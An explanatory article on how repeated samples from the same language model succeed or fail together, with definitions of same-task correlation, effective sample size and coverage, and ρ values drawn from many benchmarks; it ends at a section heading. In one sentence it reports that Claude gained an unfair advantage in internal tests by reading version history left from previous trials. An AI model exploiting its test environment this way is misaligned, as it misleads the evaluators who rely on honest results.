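# Correlated errors across repeated samples from the same language model

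## In what sense are repeated samples from one model independent?

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. Engineers often run a model several times on one task, then keep an answer that passes a test, take a vote, or let a second model pick the best one. This practice, called repeated sampling, has become a standard way to get better results from a trained model.

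How much retrying helps depends on whether the attempts fail independently. Suppose a model fails one time in five. If its failures are independent, two attempts both fail one time in twenty-five, and five attempts all fail about once in three thousand. If the model instead fails on the same fifth of the tasks every time, retrying doesn't help. Independence also matters in risk assessment, for example when estimating how likely a model is to succeed at a harmful task at least once in ten attempts. Samples from the same model can be independent when the prompt is fixed and correlated when the task varies.

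### How a model produces a sample

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random, and the model repeats the step with that token added to the text. This random draw is called "sampling". *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives it as the ordinary reason why the same question gets different answers. By extension, a "sample" or "attempt" is one run of a model on a task, without access to its other runs.

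Temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(z_i / T). If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1, the probability of the more likely one rises to about 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at T = 2. Runs therefore vary more at higher temperatures.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should give the same answer. Commercial services still return varying answers at this setting, and Thinking Machines traced most of the variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Users have no control over the other traffic, so its effect looks random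 to them.

Users of the newest models often cannot set the temperature. Repeated runs of these models still vary, but the provider decides by how much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses the model's reasoning mode, which is the only mode GPT-6 Astra has. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

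### Ways of using several attempts

The simplest method is to retry until an attempt succeeds. This requires a checker to decide whether each attempt succeeded, such as a test suite for code, a proof assistant for mathematics, a scoring model or a person. The statistic for this method is coverage, also written pass@k, which is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Other uses need every attempt to succeed, as when a customer-service agent handles refunds. For such uses, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, recommends the all-success rate, written pass^k, which is the share of cases in which all k attempts on a task succeed.

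Often no checker is available, and the system must still return one answer. It usually does this by voting. Under a strict majority rule, an answer needs more than half of the votes, while under plurality it only has to be the most common. Self-consistency applies plurality voting to reasoning problems. The model writes out its reasoning several times, and the system returns the most common final answer. The alternative is best-of-n, in which the system samples n answers and returns the one that a scoring model or test ranks highest. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that all these methods use the same set of attempts but respond differently to correlation among them.

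### Independent on one task, correlated over many

Repeated attempts are independent once the task, model, prompt and settings are fixed, in the sense that the random draws in one attempt have no connection with those in another. Each fresh attempt starts from the same text and the same probabilities, so each succeeds with the same probability q, the task-level success rate. Someone who already knows q learns nothing about the second attempt from the failure of the first.

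But "each task has its own success rate," as Anthropic puts it, so q might be 90% on one task and 50% on another. Usually nobody knows q for the task at hand.

Tosses of bent coins behave the same way. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag of differently bent coins, without looking at its shape, and tosses it twice. The two tosses are independent given that coin. But a first toss of tails is evidence that the coin favours tails, which makes tails more probable on the second toss. Over many draws from the bag, first and second tosses are therefore correlated, even though neither toss influences the other.

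*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) analyzes this question for language models. A task is drawn at random from some population, and the model attempts it twice.

1. On a task with success rate q, one attempt succeeds with probability q. The average over tasks is μ = E[q], the ordinary accuracy score.
2. On that same task both attempts succeed with probability q × q, because they are independent once q is given. The average over tasks is ν = E[q²].
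3. If the attempts were also independent over the whole population, both would succeed with probability μ². The excess, ν − μ², is the covariance of the two outcomes. It equals the variance of q, so it measures how unevenly difficulty is spread.
4. A single success-or-failure outcome has variance μ(1 − μ). Dividing the covariance by this gives the same-task correlation:

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

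Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation. It cannot be negative because a variance is never negative, and it cannot exceed 1 because q² is never larger than q when q is between 0 and 1. It is 0 only when every task has the same success rate, and 1 only when the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

Three imaginary worlds show the range. In each of them the model succeeds on 80% of single attempts.

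- World A: every task has q = 0.8.
- World B: 80% of tasks have q = 1 and the other 20% have q = 0.
- World C: 75% of tasks are easy, with q = 0.98, and 25% are hard, with q = 0.26.

| Outcome of two attempts | Formula | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | ν | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.737 |
| Both wrong | 1 − 2μ + ν | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.137 |
| One right, one wrong | 2(μ − ν) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.126 |
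| Same-task correlation ρ | (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ)) | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |

Running each task once gives a benchmark score of 80% in all three worlds. Running each task a second time is enough to distinguish them, because the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree gives ν directly. Liu's main practical point is that identifying ρ requires a second marked attempt per task, since one attempt identifies only μ.

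World C also shows where the correlation comes from. Suppose the first attempt fails. Hard tasks produce 0.185 of the total failure probability of 0.20, so the probability that the task is hard rises from 25% to 92.5%, and the probability that a second attempt also fails rises from 0.20 to 0.686. The first failure changes only the observer's estimate of which kind of task this is, and has no effect on the second attempt itself. In general, the probability of a second failure after a first is (1 − μ) + ρμ.

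Sampling at temperature 0 comes close to producing World B in practice. If the software always picks the most probable token and the arithmetic never varies, every retry of a task gives the same output, so q is either 0 or 1 for each task.

For k attempts, the same averaging gives a coverage of 1 − E[(1 − q)^k] and an all-success rate of E[q^k]. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one success and raises the chance that every attempt succeeds. With three attempts, coverage is 99% in World A, 90% in World C and 80% in World B, while the all-success rate is 51%, 71% and 80%, respectively.

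Published calculations often skip the averaging. Anthropic illustrates the all-success rate with an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials, and cubes 0.75 to get about 42% for three trials. That is correct for a single task with q = 0.75. If the 75% is an average over a benchmark, the all-success rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents by Xuan-Bach Le and co-authors, explicitly assumes that trials are independent and identically distributed for both pass@k and pass^k unless it notes otherwise.

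Bay and Yearick show that the coin-toss model applies even if real attempts are not literally tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, as long as the order of the attempts carries no information. For example, "right, wrong, wrong" must be as likely as "wrong, wrong, right". By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, the outcomes then behave as if chance had first picked a hidden success rate and then tossed a coin with that bias (strictly, the theorem needs a series of attempts that could go on for ever). But the hidden rate may not depend on the task alone. If it also shifts from one session to the next on the same task, the attempts within a session share more than the task's difficulty. This is within-task dependence, which Bay and Yearick measured as close to zero for one small language model under ordinary sampling.

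### The effective number of samples

Correlated attempts carry less information about a model's average accuracy than the same number of independent ones. Surveys have the same problem. Five people from one household tend to resemble each other, so a pollster learns less about the country from interviewing them than from interviewing five strangers. Leslie Kish's correction for surveys also applies to language models, with each task treated as a household and the attempts at it as the household's members.

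Take n attempts on one randomly drawn task and count the successes. The variance of that count has two parts: n variances of μ(1 − μ) each, and n(n − 1) covariances of ρμ(1 − μ) each. Adding them up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed success share:

μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent observations the variance would be μ(1 − μ) / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of samples:

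n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of independent observations levels off at 1/ρ, which is ten when ρ = 0.1. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at this correlation, the tenth attempt adds about a quarter of an independent observation and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth. If the correlation varies between pairs of attempts, the formula still holds with ρ as the average over pairs.

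In World C the ceiling is 1/0.61, or about 1.6. If a tester there runs 100 tasks ten times each, the thousand runs carry as much information as about 155 independent observations, and the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 3.2 percentage points. Running a thousand different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.3 points.

All of this concerns how precisely we can estimate μ, the average over the population of tasks. When estimating q for one particular task, ten fresh attempts count as ten independent observations.

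The effective number also gives poor predictions of coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once. In World C, ten attempts at a task have an effective number of about 1.5. Putting 1.5 attempts into the formula for independent failures gives a predicted coverage of roughly 92%. The true figure is 98.8%, and it approaches 100% with more attempts, because about one attempt in four succeeds even on the hard tasks.

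ρ also does not determine how high coverage can go. Suppose another population has q of about 0.92 on 87% of tasks and q = 0 on the remaining 13%. Its average success is 0.80 and its ρ is 0.61, as in World C, so its two-attempt table is identical too. But its coverage can never exceed 87%. The two populations differ in their hardest tasks, and average success and ρ alone do not capture that difference.

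Voting depends on whether the right answer is the most common one on each task. If every question in World C had only two possible answers, a vote over many samples would be right on the easy tasks and wrong on the hard ones. It would score 75%, which is worse than a single attempt. If the wrong answers on the hard tasks were scattered over many values, and none reached 26% of the votes, the same vote would approach 100%. Both cases have the same success rates and therefore the same ρ.

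### What breaks independence on a single task

Liu states that attempts on one task are independent only if, given q, the remaining randomness is drawn anew for each attempt. Several common practices violate this condition.

The most common way for samples to lose independence is probably a retry that starts from the earlier attempt. A coding agent whose first patch fails will often keep the failed patch and the error message in its context. The second attempt has a different prompt and therefore a different chance of success. The error message may raise that chance, and a wrong idea left in the context may lower it, but either way the probability that both attempts succeed is not q². Answers also become more similar when models can read one another's work. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of models make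 rough numerical estimates and then revise them after reading their teammates' answers. Three rounds of this cut the spread of answers within a team by 93%.

Leftovers from earlier runs have a similar effect, and they are easier to overlook because each run looks fresh. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. In some of the company's internal tests, though, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous trials. In the extreme case, a system stores its first answer and returns it for every later request, so the repeated requests yield only one sample. Reusing the same random seed can have the same effect.

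Prompt versions are a subtler case, because samples that share a prompt also share any bias from its wording. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran 15 openly available models in teams of 2 to 30. Teammates shared a prompt, and for some of the models its wording differed between runs. Measured against the average error for a given question in the same run, teammates' errors were practically uncorrelated, between −0.01 and +0.03 depending on the model. Measured against the question's average error over all runs, they correlated at up to 0.65.

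The two figures describe the same answers, which suggests a rule for sorting such cases. A circumstance that stays the same for every attempt anyone will make on a task, such as a permanent system prompt, is part of q and leaves the attempts independent. A circumstance that is shared within a batch but changes between batches makes the attempts in a batch dependent, even on a single task. Retrieved documents can be either kind. If a system looks up the same five web pages each time, a misleading page lowers q. If it searches once per session and gives the results to all ten attempts, a bad search can make all ten fail, when a fresh search in another session might have let them succeed.

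Within-task dependence adds to the correlation that uneven difficulty produces. Bay and Yearick give the total as ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w, where ρ_b comes from differences between tasks and ρ_w from dependence within them. A within-task correlation of 0.1 would raise the total from 0.61 to about 0.65 in World C. In World A, it would raise the total from 0 to 0.1 and limit the effective number of samples, previously unbounded, to at most ten.

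## How strongly do attempts on the same task succeed or fail together?

In most published measurements on a single model, the same-task correlation ρ lies between 0.4 and 0.7. If μ is the model's average success rate, the average chance of success right after a failed attempt is μ(1 − ρ), so ρ is the fraction by which one failure lowers the chance of success. For example, if a model succeeds on half of its attempts and ρ is 0.5, a retry after a failure succeeds 25% of the time.

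### Mathematics problems sampled thousands of times

The most heavily sampled data come from Brown and colleagues, who had two of Meta's Llama 3 models attempt each of a set of math problems 10,000 times. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). With that many attempts, the observed share of successes on a problem is very close to q, so Bay and Yearick could calculate the spread of q almost directly. They found that the 70-billion-parameter model had a lower ρ than the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K (0.41 versus 0.47) but a higher one on MATH (0.61 versus 0.48).

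At these values, 10,000 attempts at one problem provide about as much information about average accuracy as two independent observations. Extra attempts also do little to improve the estimate of ρ once q is well known. For the larger model on GSM8K, the 95% interval for ρ is still wide, from 0.24 to 0.54, probably because the model gets 93% of answers right and a few hard problems determine the estimate. Narrowing the interval would require testing the model on more problems.

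Brown and colleagues drew every attempt independently, so their logs show only the correlation that comes from uneven difficulty. Bay and Yearick looked for within-task dependence in logs of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If attempts in the same session shared some influence besides the problem's difficulty, the problem's success rate would vary between sessions more than expected by chance. After subtracting the chance variation, they estimated a within-task correlation of 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). For a problem with a success rate of 27%, the model's average, this corresponds to a drift of about one percentage point between sessions. The total ρ was 0.40, nearly all of it from differences between problems.

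This is good evidence for plain question answering with a fixed prompt, but weaker evidence for agents, because their working environment can also change between sessions.

### Numerical estimates and the limits of averaging

Fortuna and Bertalanič found much higher correlations on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers from their 15 models, about 350 per model for each of 529 questions, before any model saw another's work. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate of 10,000 when the true value is one million has an error of −2.

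They then split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and a residual specific to the single answer. Across questions, the shared part accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance, which makes ρ about 0.91. This is a correlation between the sizes and directions of errors, so it isn't directly comparable with a correlation between passes and failures.

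Averaging can shrink only the residuals, which make up less than a tenth of the variance. Averaging thirty answers removes 29/30 of that part. In the experiment, this reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and at most 5.4%, compared with a single answer. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

The teams gain little because a model tends to miss a given question by a similar amount every time. Dependence between teammates within a run is practically absent, so it does not explain the small gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič assembled artificial teams by drawing answers to the same question at random, and real teams of thirty did almost exactly as well.

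Some of that shared error comes from a pattern in all 15 models, which overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. This pattern explains a median of only 17% of the shared error. An audit of the answer key found possible errors in 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so most of the shared error comes from the models or the questions themselves.

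*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an even higher figure, but for three different models rather than repeated attempts by one. It compared daily calls on US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. When all three rated the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously said "Buy" 97% of the time. Identical calls on the same stock must be right or wrong together, so near-total agreement makes a correlation near 1 almost unavoidable. The result shows how strong a bias different models can share.

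### How to calculate ρ from published success rates

Papers on agents rarely print ρ, but many print numbers that determine it. Since pass^1 is the average success rate μ and pass^2 is ν, the definition of ρ becomes:

ρ = (pass^2 − (pass^1)²) / (pass^1 × (1 − pass^1))

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, prints both for four frontier models of late 2026. The models worked as agents in two simulated banks, on 25 single-turn assignments and 25 multi-turn assignments in which a simulated employee could approve requests or change the instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times, and an attempt counted as a full pass only if it met every scored requirement. On the single-turn tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass^1 of 42.0% and a pass^2 of 32.7%, so

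ρ = (0.327 − 0.176) / (0.42 × 0.58) = 0.62

The same calculation gives 0.56 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.41 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.22 for Grok 4.7. On the multi-turn tasks, the values are 0.75 for Sol, 0.41 for Opus, 0.30 for Gemini and 0.12 for Grok.

These figures are rough because each setting had only 25 tasks, but the gap between Sol and Grok on multi-turn tasks is visible in the raw counts. Their average success rates were similar, at 42.5% and 36.5%. Sol's eight attempts all had the same result on 16 of the 25 tasks, passing every time on 5 and failing every time on 11. Grok's eight attempts all had the same result on only 3 tasks, and all of those were failures.

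The conversion needs a pass^2 computed from pairs of different attempts. If a model passes five of eight attempts, 10 of the 28 possible pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.357. Squaring 5/8 gives 0.391, which is too high because it also pairs each attempt with itself. The error is larger with fewer attempts. With three attempts per task, squaring the observed rates would produce an apparent ρ of 0.33 even if every task had the same success rate.

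Some papers report how often repeated runs disagree instead. On a task with success rate q, two attempts disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and three attempts give a mixture of successes and failures with probability 3q(1 − q). If D is the share of tasks on which two runs disagree, and M is the share with mixed results over three runs, then:

ρ = 1 − D / (2μ(1 − μ)) = 1 − M / (3μ(1 − μ))

Dividing by μ(1 − μ) matters because disagreement is naturally most common when the success rate is near one half. For example, *ComponentBench* (2026) ran computer-use agents twice on 278 tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, in the benchmark's browser mode, succeeded 85.4% of the time and changed its result on 9.0% of tasks. GPT-5 mini, in Pixel mode, succeeded 52.5% of the time and changed its result on 17.3%. Although GPT-5 mini changed its results almost twice as often, the two values of ρ are nearly identical, at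 0.64 and 0.65. GPT-5 mini's score was the same in both runs because its gains and losses cancelled out. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that results on individual tasks are stable.

The three-run version applies to *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 73 simulated aircraft emergencies. Of the 876 combinations of model and task, 268 (30.6%) had mixed results over three runs. The average success rate was 39%, so the pooled ρ is about 0.57. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, gives the same value. Its agents succeeded 49.2% of the time, and rerunning the same model on the same task under the basic software setup changed the outcome in 21.4% of pairs. Both estimates pool several models, and differences in ability between models add to the spread of q, so the typical ρ for one of these models is probably somewhat lower.

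### Agents that repeat the same task

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports ρ directly for agents doing a kind of scientific research. Each agent runs experiments on a simulated system, within a limited budget, and writes a program to predict how the system behaves under new conditions. Four agents made three attempts per system. The correlation was 0.45 for GPT 6 Astra and 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1, each tested on 20 systems, and 0.66 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, each tested on 80.

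In the same data, GPT and Claude together succeeded in 55% of their attempts, but in only 30% of those that followed a failed first attempt on the same system. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the rate fell from 21% to 6%. The simulated experiments had fresh measurement noise in each new attempt, so the outcomes may have been a little less correlated than they would be across exact repeats.

Attempts on the same software engineering task also tend to succeed or fail together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of issues per attempt. If it had the same chance on every issue, five attempts would solve 88% of issues at least once and 0.5% every time. The actual figures were 52.9% and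 15.5%. An agent built on Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of issues per attempt. Equal chances would give 99% solved at least once in five attempts and 10% every time, but the actual figures were 76.2% and 49.1%.

We can estimate ρ from these figures by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates. The fit gives a ρ of about 0.6 for the DeepSWE agent and 0.7 for the Devstral agent. The figures don't determine ρ exactly, because they describe five attempts rather than two.

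*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, four in each of two sessions. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. Variation within tasks was 34% of the variance that fully independent runs would have, so ρ is about 0.66. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.92 between the two sessions, but that figure compares totals of four runs, which average out some of the chance variation in single runs. The sessions had 103 and 97 successes out of 512 runs each, a difference well within chance. This suggests that neither session was generally better than the other, although shifts on individual tasks could have cancelled out.

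*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) also reports mostly all-or-nothing results. The agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28, and its overall success rate was 68%. These figures put ρ between about 0.61 and 0.83, depending on how the successes were spread over the other 45 tasks.

Two other measurements are higher, and each has a feature that may explain why. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran agents five times per task on long professional assignments. For a Claude Sonnet model, the variance of scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, which gives a ρ of 0.78. But these scores include partial credit, and the paper excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure faults, which would probably have added variation within tasks.

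Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, studied how agents recover after something goes wrong partway through a task. One archive of their runs, most likely from the small open model Qwen3-8B, contains 144 recovery attempts that were each executed twice. Both executions failed in 49 cases, both succeeded in 85, and the results split in 10. If the executions were independent, about 68 pairs would have split, so the correlation is about 0.85. Both executions in a pair started from the same saved state, so their earlier steps were identical. Fresh attempts at the whole task can also differ in those earlier steps, so this figure probably overstates the correlation between ordinary retries.

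Xu and colleagues also show why raw agreement is a poor substitute for ρ. They compared three actions for recovering from failed tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and checked whether separate sets of runs ranked the same actions as best. The sets agreed 85% of the time, but only because every action had failed in both sets of every matching pair, which left the actions tied at zero. If a model fails almost every attempt, its attempts will almost always agree, even if ρ is 0.

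### Why ρ is not a constant of a model

The same model can have very different correlations on different sets of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the distribution of success rates depends on both the agent and the mix of tasks. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. With those rates fixed, ρ is 0.30 if 75% of attempts are on the harder task, 0.36 if attempts are split equally, 0.10 if 95% are on the harder task, and 0 if only one task remains.

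Real benchmarks behave the same way. *ORAgentBench* (2026) includes three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on operations research problems, grouped by difficulty. Its results imply a ρ of about 0.52 on the easy and medium problems, but only 0.17 on the hard ones. On the hard problems, the model succeeded 13.7% of the time, and a success in one run usually did not recur in another. In Ji and colleagues' data, scientific domain alone accounted for 41.5% of the variance in outcomes. A benchmark limited to one of those domains would lose that source of correlation.

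Improving a model can raise or lower ρ. For an equal mix of the two tasks above, ρ is 0.36. If a better model had ten times the odds of success on both tasks, its success rates would be 71% and 98%, and ρ would fall to 0.13. If the improvement instead only raised the success rate on the easier task from 80% to 100%, ρ would rise to 0.67.

The average success rate is therefore not enough to predict ρ. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max each succeeded in 59% of runs, but Gemini succeeded in all three runs on 31 of the 73 tasks, and Qwen on 37. Depending on how their other successes were distributed across tasks, ρ was between 0.30 and 0.64 for Gemini and between 0.66 and 0.83 for Qwen.

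Temperature also affects ρ, since it changes the success rates. With one of the two software frameworks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of issues at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. At temperature 0, ρ was still below 1. If the agents had repeated themselves exactly, all ten runs would have had the same score, but the standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points.

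Wrong answer keys can make a model's attempts look correlated when they aren't. Suppose a model answers 98% of attempts correctly on every question, so its true ρ is 0. If 2% of the questions have a wrong key, the model is marked wrong on those every time, and the measured ρ rises to 0.49. For a model that is right half the time on every question, the same faulty key would produce a ρ of only 0.02. When a very accurate model shows a high correlation, the answer key is therefore worth checking before attributing the correlation to the model. Random grading mistakes lower the measured ρ, because they make identical attempts look different.

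### Rare failures of accurate models

When a model seldom fails, μ is close to 1, and the chance that a retry fails after a first failure is close to ρ. For example, the larger Llama model failed on 7% of its GSM8K attempts overall, but with a ρ of 0.41, a retry after a failure fails about 45% of the time.

Failures can also cluster on very specific inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated large numbers of grade-school problems by changing the values in fixed templates, and found that a small subset of inputs accounted for most failures. On one template, about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved particular values, for example when the problem required multiplying 35 by 43. They found similar concentrations in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. Because the failures were concentrated, they could estimate tiny failure rates with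 up to 156 times fewer runs by sampling the failure-prone values more often.

These results show which inputs tend to fail, but not how often a retry of the same input fails. Suppose a model fails on one attempt in a thousand. If all its failures fall on one in 500 inputs, and it fails on those inputs half the time, ρ is 0.50. If they fall on one in 100 inputs, and it fails on those a tenth of the time, ρ is 0.10. Failures cluster in both cases, but retries are much less useful in the first.

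The models in that study are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Evidence on stronger models mostly concerns common failures. In one of Rupawalla's banking tasks, which required dividing $40,000 among partners, Gemini 4 Argon got the allocation wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven of eight. All fifteen failed attempts had the same wrong payments, consistent with leaving out $275 owed to the partnership. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got the allocation right every time. On another task, all 32 attempts by the four models failed the same check.

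Other failures are much less systematic. Yuan and colleagues looked at the procedure steps missing from failed runs in the cockpit. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of these steps appeared in another run of the same task by the same model. Those models could often perform the missing steps, but not reliably. A retry is more likely to fix this kind of failure than a mistake like the one with the partners' payments.

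### The measurements side by side

The table lists values of ρ for repeated attempts by the same model. An asterisk marks a value calculated from published rates or counts. The other values appear in the papers.

| Task type | Model | Attempts per task | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.47 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 0.41 |
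| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.48 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 0.61 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Llama 3.2 1B | 256 in each of 5 sessions | 0.40 |
| Fermi estimates, size and direction of error | 15 open models (median) | about 350 | 0.91 |
| Scientific modelling | GPT 6 Astra | 3 | 0.45 |
| Scientific modelling | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 0.55 |
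| Scientific modelling | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 3 | 0.66 |
| Scientific modelling | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 0.69 |
| Banking, single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 8 | 0.22* |
| Banking, single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 0.41* |
| Banking, single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 0.56* |
| Banking, single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 0.62* |
| Banking, multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 8 | 0.12* |
| Banking, multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 0.30* |
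| Banking, multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 0.41* |
| Banking, multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 0.75* |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | DeepSWE-preview | 10 | about 0.6* |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Devstral-2 | 10 | about 0.7* |
| Coding tasks | Small coding agent | 8 | 0.66* |
| Computer use | GPT-5.4 mini | 2 | 0.64* |
| Computer use | GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.65* |
| Operations research, easy and medium | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 0.52* |
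| Operations research, hard | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 0.17* |
| Professional assignments, scores with partial credit | Claude Sonnet | 5 | 0.78 |
| Recovery from a saved state | Probably Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.85* |

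## How much do retries help when a success can be recognised?

If a checker accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one, extra attempts never lower coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once. But coverage rises more slowly than it would if every task had the average success rate, because later attempts go mostly to hard tasks.

### Why coverage falls short of the independent formula

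If every task had the average success rate μ, the miss rate (the chance that all k attempts at a task fail) would be (1 − μ)^k, and coverage would be 1 − (1 − μ)^k. When the success rate q varies between tasks, the miss rate is instead the average E[(1 − q)^k]. Bay and Yearick use Jensen's inequality, a standard result about curves that bend upwards, to prove that this average is at least (1 − μ)^k.

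1. For k of two or more, (1 − q)^k falls steeply as q rises from 0 and then flattens out. A straight line between any two points on this curve lies above the curve.
2. Take two tasks with different success rates. Their average miss rate is the midpoint of the straight line between them. The miss rate of a task with the average success rate is the point on the curve directly below, so it is lower.
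3. The same argument works for any mix of tasks, so E[(1 − q)^k] ≥ (1 − μ)^k.
4. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives coverage ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k. For k of two or more, the two are equal only if every task has the same q.

For two attempts, the shortfall equals the variance of q, which is ρμ(1 − μ). For more attempts, it depends on the whole distribution of q.

In World C, where 75% of tasks have q = 0.98 and 25% have q = 0.26, the miss rate after three attempts is 0.75 × 0.02³ + 0.25 × 0.74³ = 0.101. Coverage is therefore 0.899, compared with 0.992 under independence. Someone who assumed independence would expect to miss one task in 125 but would miss about one in ten. Nearly all the missed tasks would be hard ones, with q = 0.26.

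The gap can be much larger on real benchmarks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the 10,000 attempts per problem released with *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024). In this data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems on 27% of attempts on average. Ten attempts per problem would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but they solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

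### The Beta model and the falling chance of success

World C has only two kinds of task. When difficulty varies continuously, the usual model is the Beta distribution, in which the density of q is proportional to q^(α−1) × (1 − q)^(β−1). A small α puts many tasks near q = 0, and a small β puts many near q = 1. The average success rate is μ = α/(α + β) and the same-task correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1), so μ and ρ together determine α and β.

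The model makes it easy to account for failures. By Bayes' theorem, a failed attempt multiplies the density by (1 − q), which is the same as adding 1 to β. After k failures the distribution of q is Beta(α, β + k), and the next attempt succeeds with probability

α / (α + β + k)

Multiplying the chances of failure on successive attempts gives the miss rate:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

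For large k, the miss rate is approximately proportional to k^(−α), whereas for a single task it falls exponentially, as (1 − q)^k.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH has a μ of 0.27 and a ρ of 0.48, which gives α ≈ 0.29 and β ≈ 0.79. The table compares the coverage predicted from these values with the coverage that Iyengar and Brown and colleagues report.

| Attempts k | Coverage if all tasks were equally hard | Coverage in the Beta model | Measured coverage | Chance that the next attempt succeeds after k failures (Beta model) |
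|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% | 2.6% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 79% | 83% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 94% | 98% | 0.003% |

With only two numbers as input, the Beta model predicts coverage to within about four percentage points of the measured value. It underestimates coverage at the largest number of samples, where it predicts more than three times as many unsolved problems as actually remained.

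On any single task q stays the same. The chance of success falls because the tasks that remain unsolved are increasingly the hard ones.

When the miss rate follows a power law, solving the last tasks takes a great many attempts. If every task had a success rate of 27%, two or three more attempts would always halve the miss rate. Under the power law, as Bay and Yearick point out, each halving requires multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/α). For this model, that factor is about eleven.

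### How researchers explained the slow climb

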